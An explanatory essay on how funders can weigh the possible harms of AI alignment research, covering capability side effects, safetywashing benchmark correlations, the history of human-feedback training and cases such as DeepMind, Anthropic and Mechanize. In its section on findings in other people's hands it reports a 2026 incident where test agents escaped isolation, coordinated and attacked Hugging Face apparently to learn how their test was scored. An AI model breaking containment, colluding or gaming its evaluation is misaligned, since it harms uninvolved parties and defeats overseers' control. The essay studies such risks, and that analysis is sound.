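### Choosing the comparator

The reviewer first has to decide what would happen if the funder rejected the proposal. If nobody would do the work without the grant, all of the work's benefits and harms count as effects of the grant.

If an equivalent method would have appeared a year later without the grant, the grant adds one year of the method's benefits and harms. Irreversible harms aren't limited to that year, because the effects of a disaster during it would last long afterward.

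Another funder might pay for the research if this one declines. In that case the research goes ahead either way, and the effect of the grant is whatever the other funder does with the money it saves. A funder can partly check this by asking applicants where else they have applied.

For the invented proposal, we can assume that an AI company would develop a similar method about a year later. This is plausible because customers will pay for models that make fewer mistakes. The company would use the method to improve performance and keep its negative results private. So the proposal would bring the capability gain forward by about a year, while its published negative results would keep most of their value because nobody else would provide them.

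Every benefit and harm in the table should be compared with the same account of what would happen without the project. An applicant may argue that others would soon have discovered the dangerous part anyway, and also that nobody else would deliver the benefits. Both can be true, as they are here, but the applicant should have to describe one course of events in which both happen.

### Five routes to harm

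**Greater capability.** Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call side effects on capability "capabilities externalities." In one of their examples, training a model to satisfy users partly means training it to be smarter, because users prefer smarter models. In another, making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate, which ordinary AI research already tries to do. A more intelligent model can avoid accidents better but can also do more deliberate damage, so they don't claim that capability is always bad. They argue that safety researchers should concentrate on what would not improve by default, because plenty of other people are already working on capability.

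Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already enough problems to work on, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build better models. Today's models are far stronger than those of 2022, which supports their reply.

**False reassurance.** A misleading safety test does harm when someone acts on it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an example in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. A developer who chose a monitor by this score might end up with one that flags everything,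 and then learn to ignore its warnings.

Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the worry that safety work would make companies release models too early. They answered that many companies had no credible safety effort, but that the field should watch for a false sense of security in future. The first point isn't very comforting, since a company without a safety team may be especially likely to rely on one cheap test.

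**Misuse of the method.** Some safety tools can be dangerous if misused, even if they don't make any model more capable. Software that detects unusual behaviour can help an operator notice a malfunctioning AI, but a dictatorship can also use it to find dissidents. A reliable way to find backdoors in a model might make armies more willing to put AI in weapons.

**Diverted researchers.** A grant can draw researchers away from more useful work, and this harm is easy to miss because the papers they would have written don't exist. Ren, Basart and colleagues argue in *Safetywashing* (2024) that if a safety property improves automatically as models become more capable, researchers should work on problems that will persist. They also suspect that some applicants describe capability research as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. If so, a funder's call for proposals can cause the diversion.

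**Accidents during the research.** Some alignment researchers deliberately build models that misbehave, for example to test methods of detecting deception. Such a model could leak, or an agent could escape its test environment. The danger depends on how capable the system is, what it can access and how well the team contains it. A reviewer can check all of these before the work starts, so accidents are easier to control than the other routes to harm.

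### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug trial compares volunteers who get the drug with volunteers who get a placebo. A funder can't compare the world with a grant to the world without it, but it can pay to test a method's effect on a model. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how a method changes a model's safety scores and its general capabilities, which the invented team could do by training the same model with and without its method. That would show whether the method makes a model more capable, but not whether competitors would adopt it or what they would do with it.

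Laboratory results like these are surrogates, meaning measures that stand in for the outcome people care about. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a warning about relying on them. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats with drugs seemed sensible. Before the main comparison, the investigators tried the drugs on 2,309 people and kept only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient they then assigned at random to a drug or a placebo.

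According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died within an average of ten months, against 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 of 755 (8.3%) against 26 of 743 (3.5%), which is 2.4 times the risk, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. A recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, pairs these final patient numbers with a ratio of 2.5, which comes from the preliminary count. The review mainly argues that doctors applied the result too widely, to heart patients quite unlike those in the trial. Funders should be similarly careful with the analogy, because CAST shows that a sensible surrogate can mislead but is not evidence that a particular alignment benchmark does.

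The investigators discovered the problem because they could count deaths, but a funder may only ever see the surrogate. The funder can at least separate the surrogate from the outcome that matters in its table, by defining each effect as that outcome and putting benchmark scores in the evidence column.

Drugs also differ from AI research in who bears the risk. A patient who takes a medicine usually hopes to benefit from it, but most of the people whom a dangerous AI system could hurt have no connection with the grant. Opioid painkillers are the closest precedent. The National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017) describes how lawfully dispensed opioids reached many people who had not been prescribed them, and how the damage spread to families and communities. The FDA requested the study in 2016, and the committee advised the agency to take a "comprehensive, systems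 approach" to public health when making decisions about opioids.

A regulator can list harm to outsiders in the same table as the other benefits and harms. In draft guidance from 2019, the FDA puts these wider harms in the ordinary risk row of its framework, so reviewers weigh them together with side effects. A US law also recognises that the FDA may count misuse of controlled substances this way, and the agency considers the spread of disease when it reviews vaccines.

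It is less clear how to estimate that harm. The FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026) was still a draft in May 2026, seven years after the first version. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance for Industry*, calls the draft "woefully inadequate" because it lists general factors that the agency will consider but doesn't tell companies which data to provide. A funder that only asked applicants to "consider wider harms" would deserve the same complaint. The FDA was also responding to a visible epidemic, while an alignment funder wants to count harms before they happen.

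Harm from alignment research is also harder to trace than an overdose death, which is recorded on a death certificate. A better training method spreads through other people's papers and products, where it is combined with hundreds of other improvements. Even if a developer adopts the method and its models improve, the funder may never know how much of the improvement came from the grant.

### Asking researchers about their own work

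Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger that could permanently limit humanity's future. The first eight of its 15 questions cover how the work might reduce such risks, the next six cover the balance between safety and capability, and the last invites clarifications. In one question, researchers must explain how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. In the next, they must play devil's advocate and name a way the work speeds up capabilities or brings the dangers closer. The sheet also has boxes to tick, and the invented team would have to tick the one for work that helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency.

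Hendrycks and Mazeika completed five sheets as examples, two of them about their own earlier papers. One of these introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that label actions as morally good or bad. In the devil's advocate answer, they admit that they modified a popular software library to generate text faster, which helps capability research. A funder needs this kind of detail, and an outside reviewer would probably miss it. Hendrycks and Mazeika still left the box for general goals empty, reasoning that the change was minor and other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

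In their other paper, on detecting unusual inputs, they concede that the technique could strengthen totalitarian regimes but say that its "myriad benefits" outweigh this risk. They don't estimate the size of the benefits or the risk. All five sheets support the research, and the devil's advocate answer is "N/A" for a mathematical paper on why AI systems might seek power.

Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, filled in a sheet for their own paper, which divides alignment into individual, organisational, national and global levels. They accept that bad actors could use the framework to create conflicts between AI systems, but argue that such people already know how to do this. They think the good uses, however, have "remained implicit until now". Together, these answers suggest that the framework would teach bad actors little but be new to everyone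 else. That might be true, but an author could also reach this conclusion by choosing different comparators for the benefits and the harms.

Six sheets are too few to show that researchers in general are biased, and people rarely publish work they think is harmful. A clearer weakness in the design is that the sheet has no question about how likely or how large a harm would be, so an author can admit to a harm and dismiss it in the next sentence. Applicants know things about their work that reviewers don't, so a funder could keep the devil's advocate question but have someone outside the team judge the reasons for dismissing a harm.

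### Measuring what safety benchmarks track

Hendrycks and Mazeika later worked with Ren and colleagues on a more objective test. *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting capability improvements as safety progress, measures how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability.

The researchers gave a set of models 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, covering skills such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They put all the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models, and it gave each model a capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0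 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer, were:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
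| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

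For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability, and that intuition was a poor guide to which ones did. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested in 2022 that researchers could limit side effects on capability by teaching models timeless human values instead of users' preferences about tasks. But scores on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of such values and which Hendrycks helped to create, correlated with capability slightly more strongly than MT-Bench scores did.

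Including QuALITY and GPQA is less fair. Researchers use them to test methods for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. A typical experiment tests whether a supervisor with some kind of help can get the right answers, so a model's own score unsurprisingly measures capability. Ren and colleagues reply that many oversight methods have in practice become ways to get better answers to maths and science questions. The invented proposal could easily become one too.

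A more basic objection is that a correlation across models doesn't show what a safety method does to any one of them. The Brier score, which is meant to measure how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, but researchers can still use it to compare two methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this, but think a rule to hold the model constant won't last, because people who want a better score will use a better model. They point out that early research on robustness to corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, and later researchers drifted away from them. This is a good argument about a whole field, but a funder can make holding the model constant a condition of the grant.

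Rank correlations also ignore the size of differences. Safety scores could rise in perfect order with capability but only go from 50 to 52. *Safetywashing* refers to a "slope" that might deal with this, but a reader of its summary on the forum LessWrong, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that the methods section never explains the term.

Two studies from 2026 support the main finding and complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or wrongly refuse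 harmless ones, were exceptions. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other bias benchmarks, and it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Benchmarks with the same scoring format also tended to agree, and format predicted agreement better than subject did. Some of the apparent link with capability may therefore come from how researchers ask the questions.

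Wang and colleagues found that the link between safety scores and capability depended on the metric. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge when they used average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they used only the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. That second correlation had been 0.85 for their first nine models. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 in seven models, also disappeared when they had 18. They describe their analyses as exploratory, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, but the warning about small samples applies generally. The invented team couldn't settle the question of capability by testing a handful of models and reporting whichever metric looked best.

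### The table for the invented proposal

The reviewer can now list the proposal's possible benefits and harms, defining each as an event that someone could check three years after the award. The reviewer compares each one with what would happen if the company instead developed a similar method a year later.

| Effect | What would count as it happening | Without the grant | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
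| **B1. Adoption for oversight** | A leading developer uses the method to check a released model, and it catches errors that other checks missed | The company uses its version to improve performance | Promising tests on small models, but no commitment from any developer |
| **B2. Useful negative results** | The team publishes a failure, and another team changes its plans because of it | The company keeps its failures private | The team's promise to publish |
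| **H1. Faster general capability** | A leading developer uses the method in training, and its models improve on general tasks | The same improvement comes about a year later | Similar benchmarks track capability, but nobody has tested this method |
| **H2. False reassurance** | A developer releases a model because it passed the method's checks, and the model does serious harm through an error they missed | The developer relies on other checks or delays the release | Reasoning only |
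| **H3. Diverted researchers** | At least five researchers outside the team leave more useful alignment work for this topic | They stay where they are | Reasoning only |

Some of these events will be hard to observe, because developers don't always reveal how they train their models or why they release them. The funder could name a small panel in advance to decide, at the end of the three years, what probably happened. The panel would sometimes be wrong, but reviewers could all forecast its verdict and so would be forecasting the same thing.

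The rows also need clear boundaries, or the reviewer will count the same harm twice. A more capable model does more damage if its developer releases it carelessly, so a single disaster could be counted under both H1 and H2. H1 therefore covers the harm from getting capability sooner while developers check their models as carefully as before, and H2 covers the harm from checking them less carefully. B1 and H2 also overlap, because both depend on developers trusting the method, so B1 should include only the errors that the method catches. A reviewer who has already lowered B1 because the method might miss errors has counted H2 there and shouldn't subtract it again.

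H3 leaves out the team's own time and spending. Every grant uses resources that could have gone elsewhere, and the funder already accounts for this when it sets a minimum return for its grants.

The table has no rows for misuse or accidents. The reviewer can't think of a way to misuse the method except by making a model more capable, which H1 covers. An accident seems unlikely to matter because the team plans to use small models without internet access. If the team later asks to work with a developer's most advanced model, the table will need a row for accidents.

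## What past safety work that added to risk can teach a reviewer

Two of the three harms in the invented proposal's table rest on reasoning alone. Past projects might supply some evidence, because a reviewer who knew how often earlier safety work had backfired, and how, could base an estimate on that record. Six cases come up often in arguments about this. In most of them, people agree on what happened but disagree about whether it left the world worse off. The cases also differ in who funded the work. A funder can refuse a grant, but it has no say over what a company researches with its own money or who starts a company.

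### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is a training method. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for doing well. This works for a video game with a score, but badly for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people supply the goal instead. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of behaviour. If the rewards in clip A add up to R_A and those in clip B to R_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

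e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

If two clips have the same total predicted reward, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73% for the higher-scoring clip. The system trains to maximise the predicted reward while people keep comparing new clips. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be very hard to specify in a formula.

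The researchers worked mainly at DeepMind, a company, and OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Safety was part of their aim. They worried about systems whose objectives differ from what people want, and thought that a way to communicate real objectives would be a significant step. But they also predicted in the introduction that solving the problem could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". A reviewer in 2017 could have listed a capability side effect in an effects table after reading only the first page, though estimating its size would have been much harder.

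Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team used the method to make a language model follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to users' requests and to rank models' answers. It trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, then trained it further against a reward model built from the rankings, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized version's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. That version's extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

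The training made InstructGPT safer in some respects but not others. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the share of answers containing invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Bias did not improve significantly, and when the researchers told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation. Hendrycks and Mazeika were referring to this kind of training when they warned that satisfying users can increase capability.

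"Capability" is slightly misleading here, though, because the training made the model more useful to customers but at first lowered its scores on several standard tests of reading and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues call the lost performance an "alignment tax", and they wanted it to be low because developers might otherwise not adopt the method. That is a sensible goal for a safety researcher, but a method that pleases customers without lowering performance will also help developers sell the product.

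ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Google and Microsoft were soon racing each other. These facts are undisputed, but to conclude that safety research did harm, a reviewer must also infer that the boom brought dangerous systems closer and that safety research deserves a good part of the blame for the boom.

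Christiano defended the research in a 2023 essay. He argued that researchers can't get far with the harder problems of alignment until somebody has fixed the simple ones, and that more ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same ingredients. He also thought that the method mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that somebody else would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. In a footnote added later, he made what he called a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

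One critic found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, arguing that training on human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic added that the only other laboratory to have set up this kind of training was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought this was unreasonable until he learned that the critic was assuming total investment of $200–500 billion, which made the increase 2–5%. They ended up much closer than they had first sounded. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

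These guesses are about the product's effect, and the research behind it accounts for only part of any acceleration. Christiano gave more of the credit to the free chat window and to the public not having noticed how good language models already were. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a rough test of how much the research mattered. Outsiders believed it had not had the human-feedback training, and it behaved so erratically that the critic called it commercially unviable. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since earlier models without the method didn't have some of the same faults. The episode doesn't settle much, because they were all guessing how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

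The critic had a better point about what would have happened without this work. People who worked on the method had apparently said both that others would have developed it anyway, so they had done little harm, and that it might well not have happened without them, so they had done a lot of good. Christiano's account avoids this contradiction. He thought the method was certain to arrive, and that his team had made it arrive early, before it was worth much money, so that harder research could start sooner. But he conceded that much of that research then failed to work on the models of the day, which suggests that much of the head start went unused. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the research turned out to need.

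On this evidence, the side effect was real and probably amounted to weeks or months rather than years. Nobody has shown that it outweighed the benefits, which are just as hard to measure.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) makes a broader argument that depends less on the size of this particular effect. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task. Nielsen thinks its main danger is the power it would give to whoever used it, for instance to design a pandemic virus. Developers can train their own systems to refuse such requests, but he expects armies, criminals and idealists to build versions that don't. He argues that alignment research makes AI acceptable to customers, governments and the press, so it speeds up the arrival of that power without protecting anyone from it. His main example is human-feedback training. He adds that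 he very much hopes he is wrong.

If losing control of AI is the central danger, slowing research on control could be disastrous, and that research may justify speeding up AI development by a few weeks. If Nielsen is right that the power itself is the problem, the same acceleration is much harder to justify. His argument is hard for a grant reviewer to use because it counts against almost every alignment project that succeeds. But reviewers could apply his more practical test to individual proposals by asking whether the work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. A training method that only a large developer can use would do badly, and a tool that lets outsiders inspect a developer's models would do better.

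### Findings and methods in other people's hands

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model produces its answers. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", components that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. After a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head leads the model to predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Anthropic paid for the work, and the aim was to understand models well enough to make them safer.

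Later that year Fu, Dao and colleagues used small tests based on this behaviour to learn why certain alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, were worse at language. The alternatives were poor at recalling earlier words and comparing them, so the team designed a new component, H3, that did better. In 2023 Poli and colleagues used similar tests to design Hyena, which in one comparison matched a transformer's quality with 20% less computing for training.

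Capability researchers clearly used an interpretability finding here, but they may not have needed it. Computer scientists had been testing networks on similar recall tasks for years before anyone described induction heads, and would probably have found the same weakness anyway. Neither H3 nor Hyena displaced the transformer, although some commercial models use later designs in the same line. Any acceleration Anthropic's researchers caused was therefore probably small.

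The best defence of research that explains how models work is that any such explanation will be useful to anyone who builds them, and one too vague to help a designer may also be too vague to help with safety. A reviewer can still roughly distinguish research on why a model succeeds at a task, which gives designers something to copy, from research on how to tell when a model is concealing something, which gives them less. A funder worried about side effects could reasonably prefer the second kind.

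Other methods cause concern because they work equally well for any purpose. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A method that trains a model to refuse bomb-making instructions can also train it to refuse questions about a massacre. Many companies, universities and grant funders have paid for such methods, almost always to prevent harm.

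The censorship is well documented. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Companies can also censor their models without a government's involvement. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok, which later promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa.

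It is less certain how much of this depends on alignment research. Ball and Hackemann divide the tools into three groups by the stage at which they act. Filtering the training data changes what the model knows, but it requires control of the whole training process and a lot of computing. Further training, including on human feedback, requires access to the model's parameters, and a determined user can sometimes get round the result. Hidden instructions and filters on a running model are cheap and need little expertise, but their effect is superficial. A censor who wanted the cheap tools hardly needed alignment researchers to invent them, since governments were filtering websites by keyword long before chatbots existed. Censored chatbots would probably still exist without alignment research but be clumsier, and users might more easily notice what was missing.

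Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because they think it prevents serious harm. They recommend competition between models, audits and public education, and they want researchers to think more about how others could use their work. Most of these recommendations are for governments and companies, so they help a funder less than the observation that the methods can be used to enforce anyone's values.

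Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, extend the worry to future systems that could do any intellectual work much better than people. Such a system might take control from humanity if it had goals of its own, or could let a few of its operators take control if it reliably did what they wanted. They argue that reducing the risk of misalignment can therefore increase the risk of misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly do so. But they treat this as an empirical question about each technique, because in principle some approaches could reduce one risk without adding to the other. They think better governance is essential, along with work on making systems robust and on containing systems that might be misaligned.

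InstructGPT is a small example of how safety work can add to risk, since it became more toxic when the researchers instructed it to be. A reviewer can ask of any proposal whether the method makes a model follow whoever is giving the orders or restricts what anyone can order. The answer won't be clear-cut, because the developer can usually remove the restriction.

In the July 2026 case, the research itself caused the harm. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, a standard way to find out whether a model is dangerous. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

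OpenAI funded and ran this research. Unlike the other cases, this one has a date, a victim and a short chain of causes, and that particular break-in would not have happened without the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The best defence of such tests is that they give warning, since customers would soon have been running similar agents, perhaps with nobody investigating afterwards. Whether the test did more harm than good depends on what developers learned from it. But Hugging Face never agreed to take part, and finding a danger in a test is better than finding it in the world only if the test contains it. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. This is the easiest of the six cases to learn from, because reviewers can check containment in advance.

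### Founding and funding AI companies

In a 2023 discussion, an LTFF manager said that people in effective altruism and overlapping AI-risk movements were very likely responsible for some of the worst AI acceleration of the previous decade. Another participant replied that almost none of it had come from safety research, and that the source was people in those circles who worked directly on making AI more capable, with various justifications. The manager largely agreed, citing the founding of DeepMind as an example. Among technical safety projects, the manager thought human-feedback training was the most likely to have done harm.

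Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, were already worried about the dangers of AI when they started the company in 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about those dangers, introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first funder. DeepMind went on to become one of the world's leading AI laboratories, and Google bought it in 2014. No review process would have caught the introduction, because it needed no grant. The introduction may also have made little difference, since founders that capable would probably have found another investor. The founders' best defence is that somebody was going to build such a laboratory, and that person might not have worried about the dangers at all.

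Of the six cases, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is the closest to an ordinary funding decision. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, which gave it a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the research the money would fund. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT.

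If the grant did harm, the money probably wasn't the main cause. OpenAI already had rich backers, and Microsoft's first investment was more than thirty times as large as the grant. The foundation's approval may have mattered more, for example by reassuring researchers who cared about safety that OpenAI was a good place to work. The foundation's influence through Karnofsky's board seat is also hard to assess, because outsiders don't know what he achieved in private before he left the board in 2021. But a board seat gave less control than it seemed to. When the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he was back within a week.

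Some former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated purpose of making AI safe. They included Dario Amodei, who had worked on the 2017 paper about human feedback. Early investors included Jaan Tallinn, who also funds safety research. The usual comparison of a grant's cost with its benefits doesn't apply to these investments, but a reviewer can still ask whether they did harm.

The argument for Anthropic is that others would build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have a company that takes the danger seriously among the leaders. It can study the strongest models and show competitors that safety measures are affordable. The argument against is that it has become another fast competitor in a race it calls dangerous. On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The company went public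 the next day in the largest initial offering on record and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best evidence on speed. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI is helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

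METR's estimate covers the acceleration inside Anthropic, not what the rest of the industry would have done if Anthropic had never existed. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it safer, faster, or both. There would have been one fewer competitor at the front, but perhaps also less safety research on the strongest models. Founding Anthropic may have greatly raised or greatly lowered risk, and anyone who claims to know which is relying on a view about the whole future of AI.

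The sixth case began with Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and forecasts its progress to help researchers and governments see what is coming. Open Philanthropy was its main funder. In April 2025 three people from Epoch, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, started Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can train. Its goal is to automate all work. Some people in AI safety were furious that grants for tracking AI progress had helped train people who then went to work on advancing AI.

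Mechanize's founders think full automation would make people vastly richer, and they argue that it will come regardless of who builds it. The second claim is partly right about their own company, because other start-ups sell similar training environments and large laboratories would gladly have hired any of the three founders. Epoch has continued without them, and its data are still useful to people who want to regulate AI. No one has documented any harm from Mechanize that would not have happened without it. But the episode shows that a grant can have effects long after the project ends, through the skills and reputations people gained from it. A funder can do little about this except refuse to train people.

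### Why the cases don't give a base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among comparable cases. To calculate one, a reviewer needs a count of harmful grants and a count of all grants, and these six cases don't provide either count.

Only the grants to OpenAI and Epoch were identifiable decisions by a grant funder. OpenAI's supported a whole laboratory and Epoch's an institute that studies trends, so neither paid for a specific piece of alignment research. None of these cases, then, is an alignment research grant that has been shown to have backfired. This is weak evidence that such grants are safe, because hardly anyone has looked for ones that backfired.

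The LTFF manager admitted in 2023 that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well, and that they couldn't name the ten worst or estimate how bad they were. The manager said the fund was working on this. Neither the LTFF nor any other AI safety funder seems to have published such a list since. The LTFF is about to close, so it has less to lose by publishing its mistakes, and now would be a good time to try.

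The missing total matters just as much, because two grants that went badly wrong would be 1% of 200 grants but only 0.1% of 2,000. A funder knows how many grants it has made, but it would still have to decide which of them were comparable.

The list is also skewed toward famous cases. People argue about whether human-feedback training did harm because ChatGPT succeeded. If ChatGPT had flopped, nobody would ask that about the same research with the same aims. Small harms, such as a confusing paper that wasted a few researchers' time, go unrecorded. The six cases are therefore some evidence of how large the harm from safety work might be, but almost no evidence of how often it happens.

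The six cases aren't independent either. Legg helped found DeepMind and worked on the 2017 paper. Amodei worked on that paper and then helped found Anthropic, whose researchers described induction heads. OpenAI appears in three of the cases. A reviewer who treated them as separate warnings would count some of the same people and decisions several times.

Without a count, some grantmakers rely on judgement. The LTFF manager doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could be more than about 60% or 70% sure of doing more good than harm. That would put the chance of backfire at up to 30% or 40% even for good projects, depending on how many have no effect either way. The manager reached the 60% or 70% figure by thinking about how many steps separate a grant from its effects, and warned readers not to rely on it. Anything from slightly over 50% to 90% seemed defensible.

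One reader of this was surprised because they had met many people who seemed almost certain that their own work was beneficial. Someone else suggested that these people were confident about the expected effect of their work but much less confident about its actual outcome. If so, a funder's confidence in its grants is poor evidence that few of them do harm.

A useful register would have to include every grant, because a list of failures alone can't show how often grants fail. For each grant, the funder would keep the effects table from the time of the award and a panel's later verdict on whether the table was accurate and whether the project had backfired. The panel would have to be allowed to answer "We can't tell", and probably often would. The register would still miss effects that take ten years to appear. Human-feedback training would have looked harmless in 2020, three years after the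 first paper, when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it.

### What a clean record proves

A funder without a register may still say that it has supported five similar projects and none of them did any harm. The strength of this evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose that each project has the same probability p of doing harm, independently of the others. The chance that n projects all turn out harmless is then

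(1 − p)^n.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The conventional upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a funder has backed five projects and none did harm, the upper limit on the rate of harmful projects is 45%. At that rate, the funder would still have about a one in twenty chance of seeing five harmless projects in a row. The limit falls to about 9.5% after 30 harmless projects and to 1% after 299. It is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. But five harmless projects are too few to rule out even the LTFF manager's pessimistic range.

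The formula also assumes that the funder would notice any harm. If it notices only a fraction d of harmful projects, the chance that one project appears harmless is 1 − p × d, and the upper limit becomes the previous limit divided by d:

| Projects with no known harm | Funder notices every harm | Notices half | Notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% | No limit |
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No limit |
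| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 49% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.9% |

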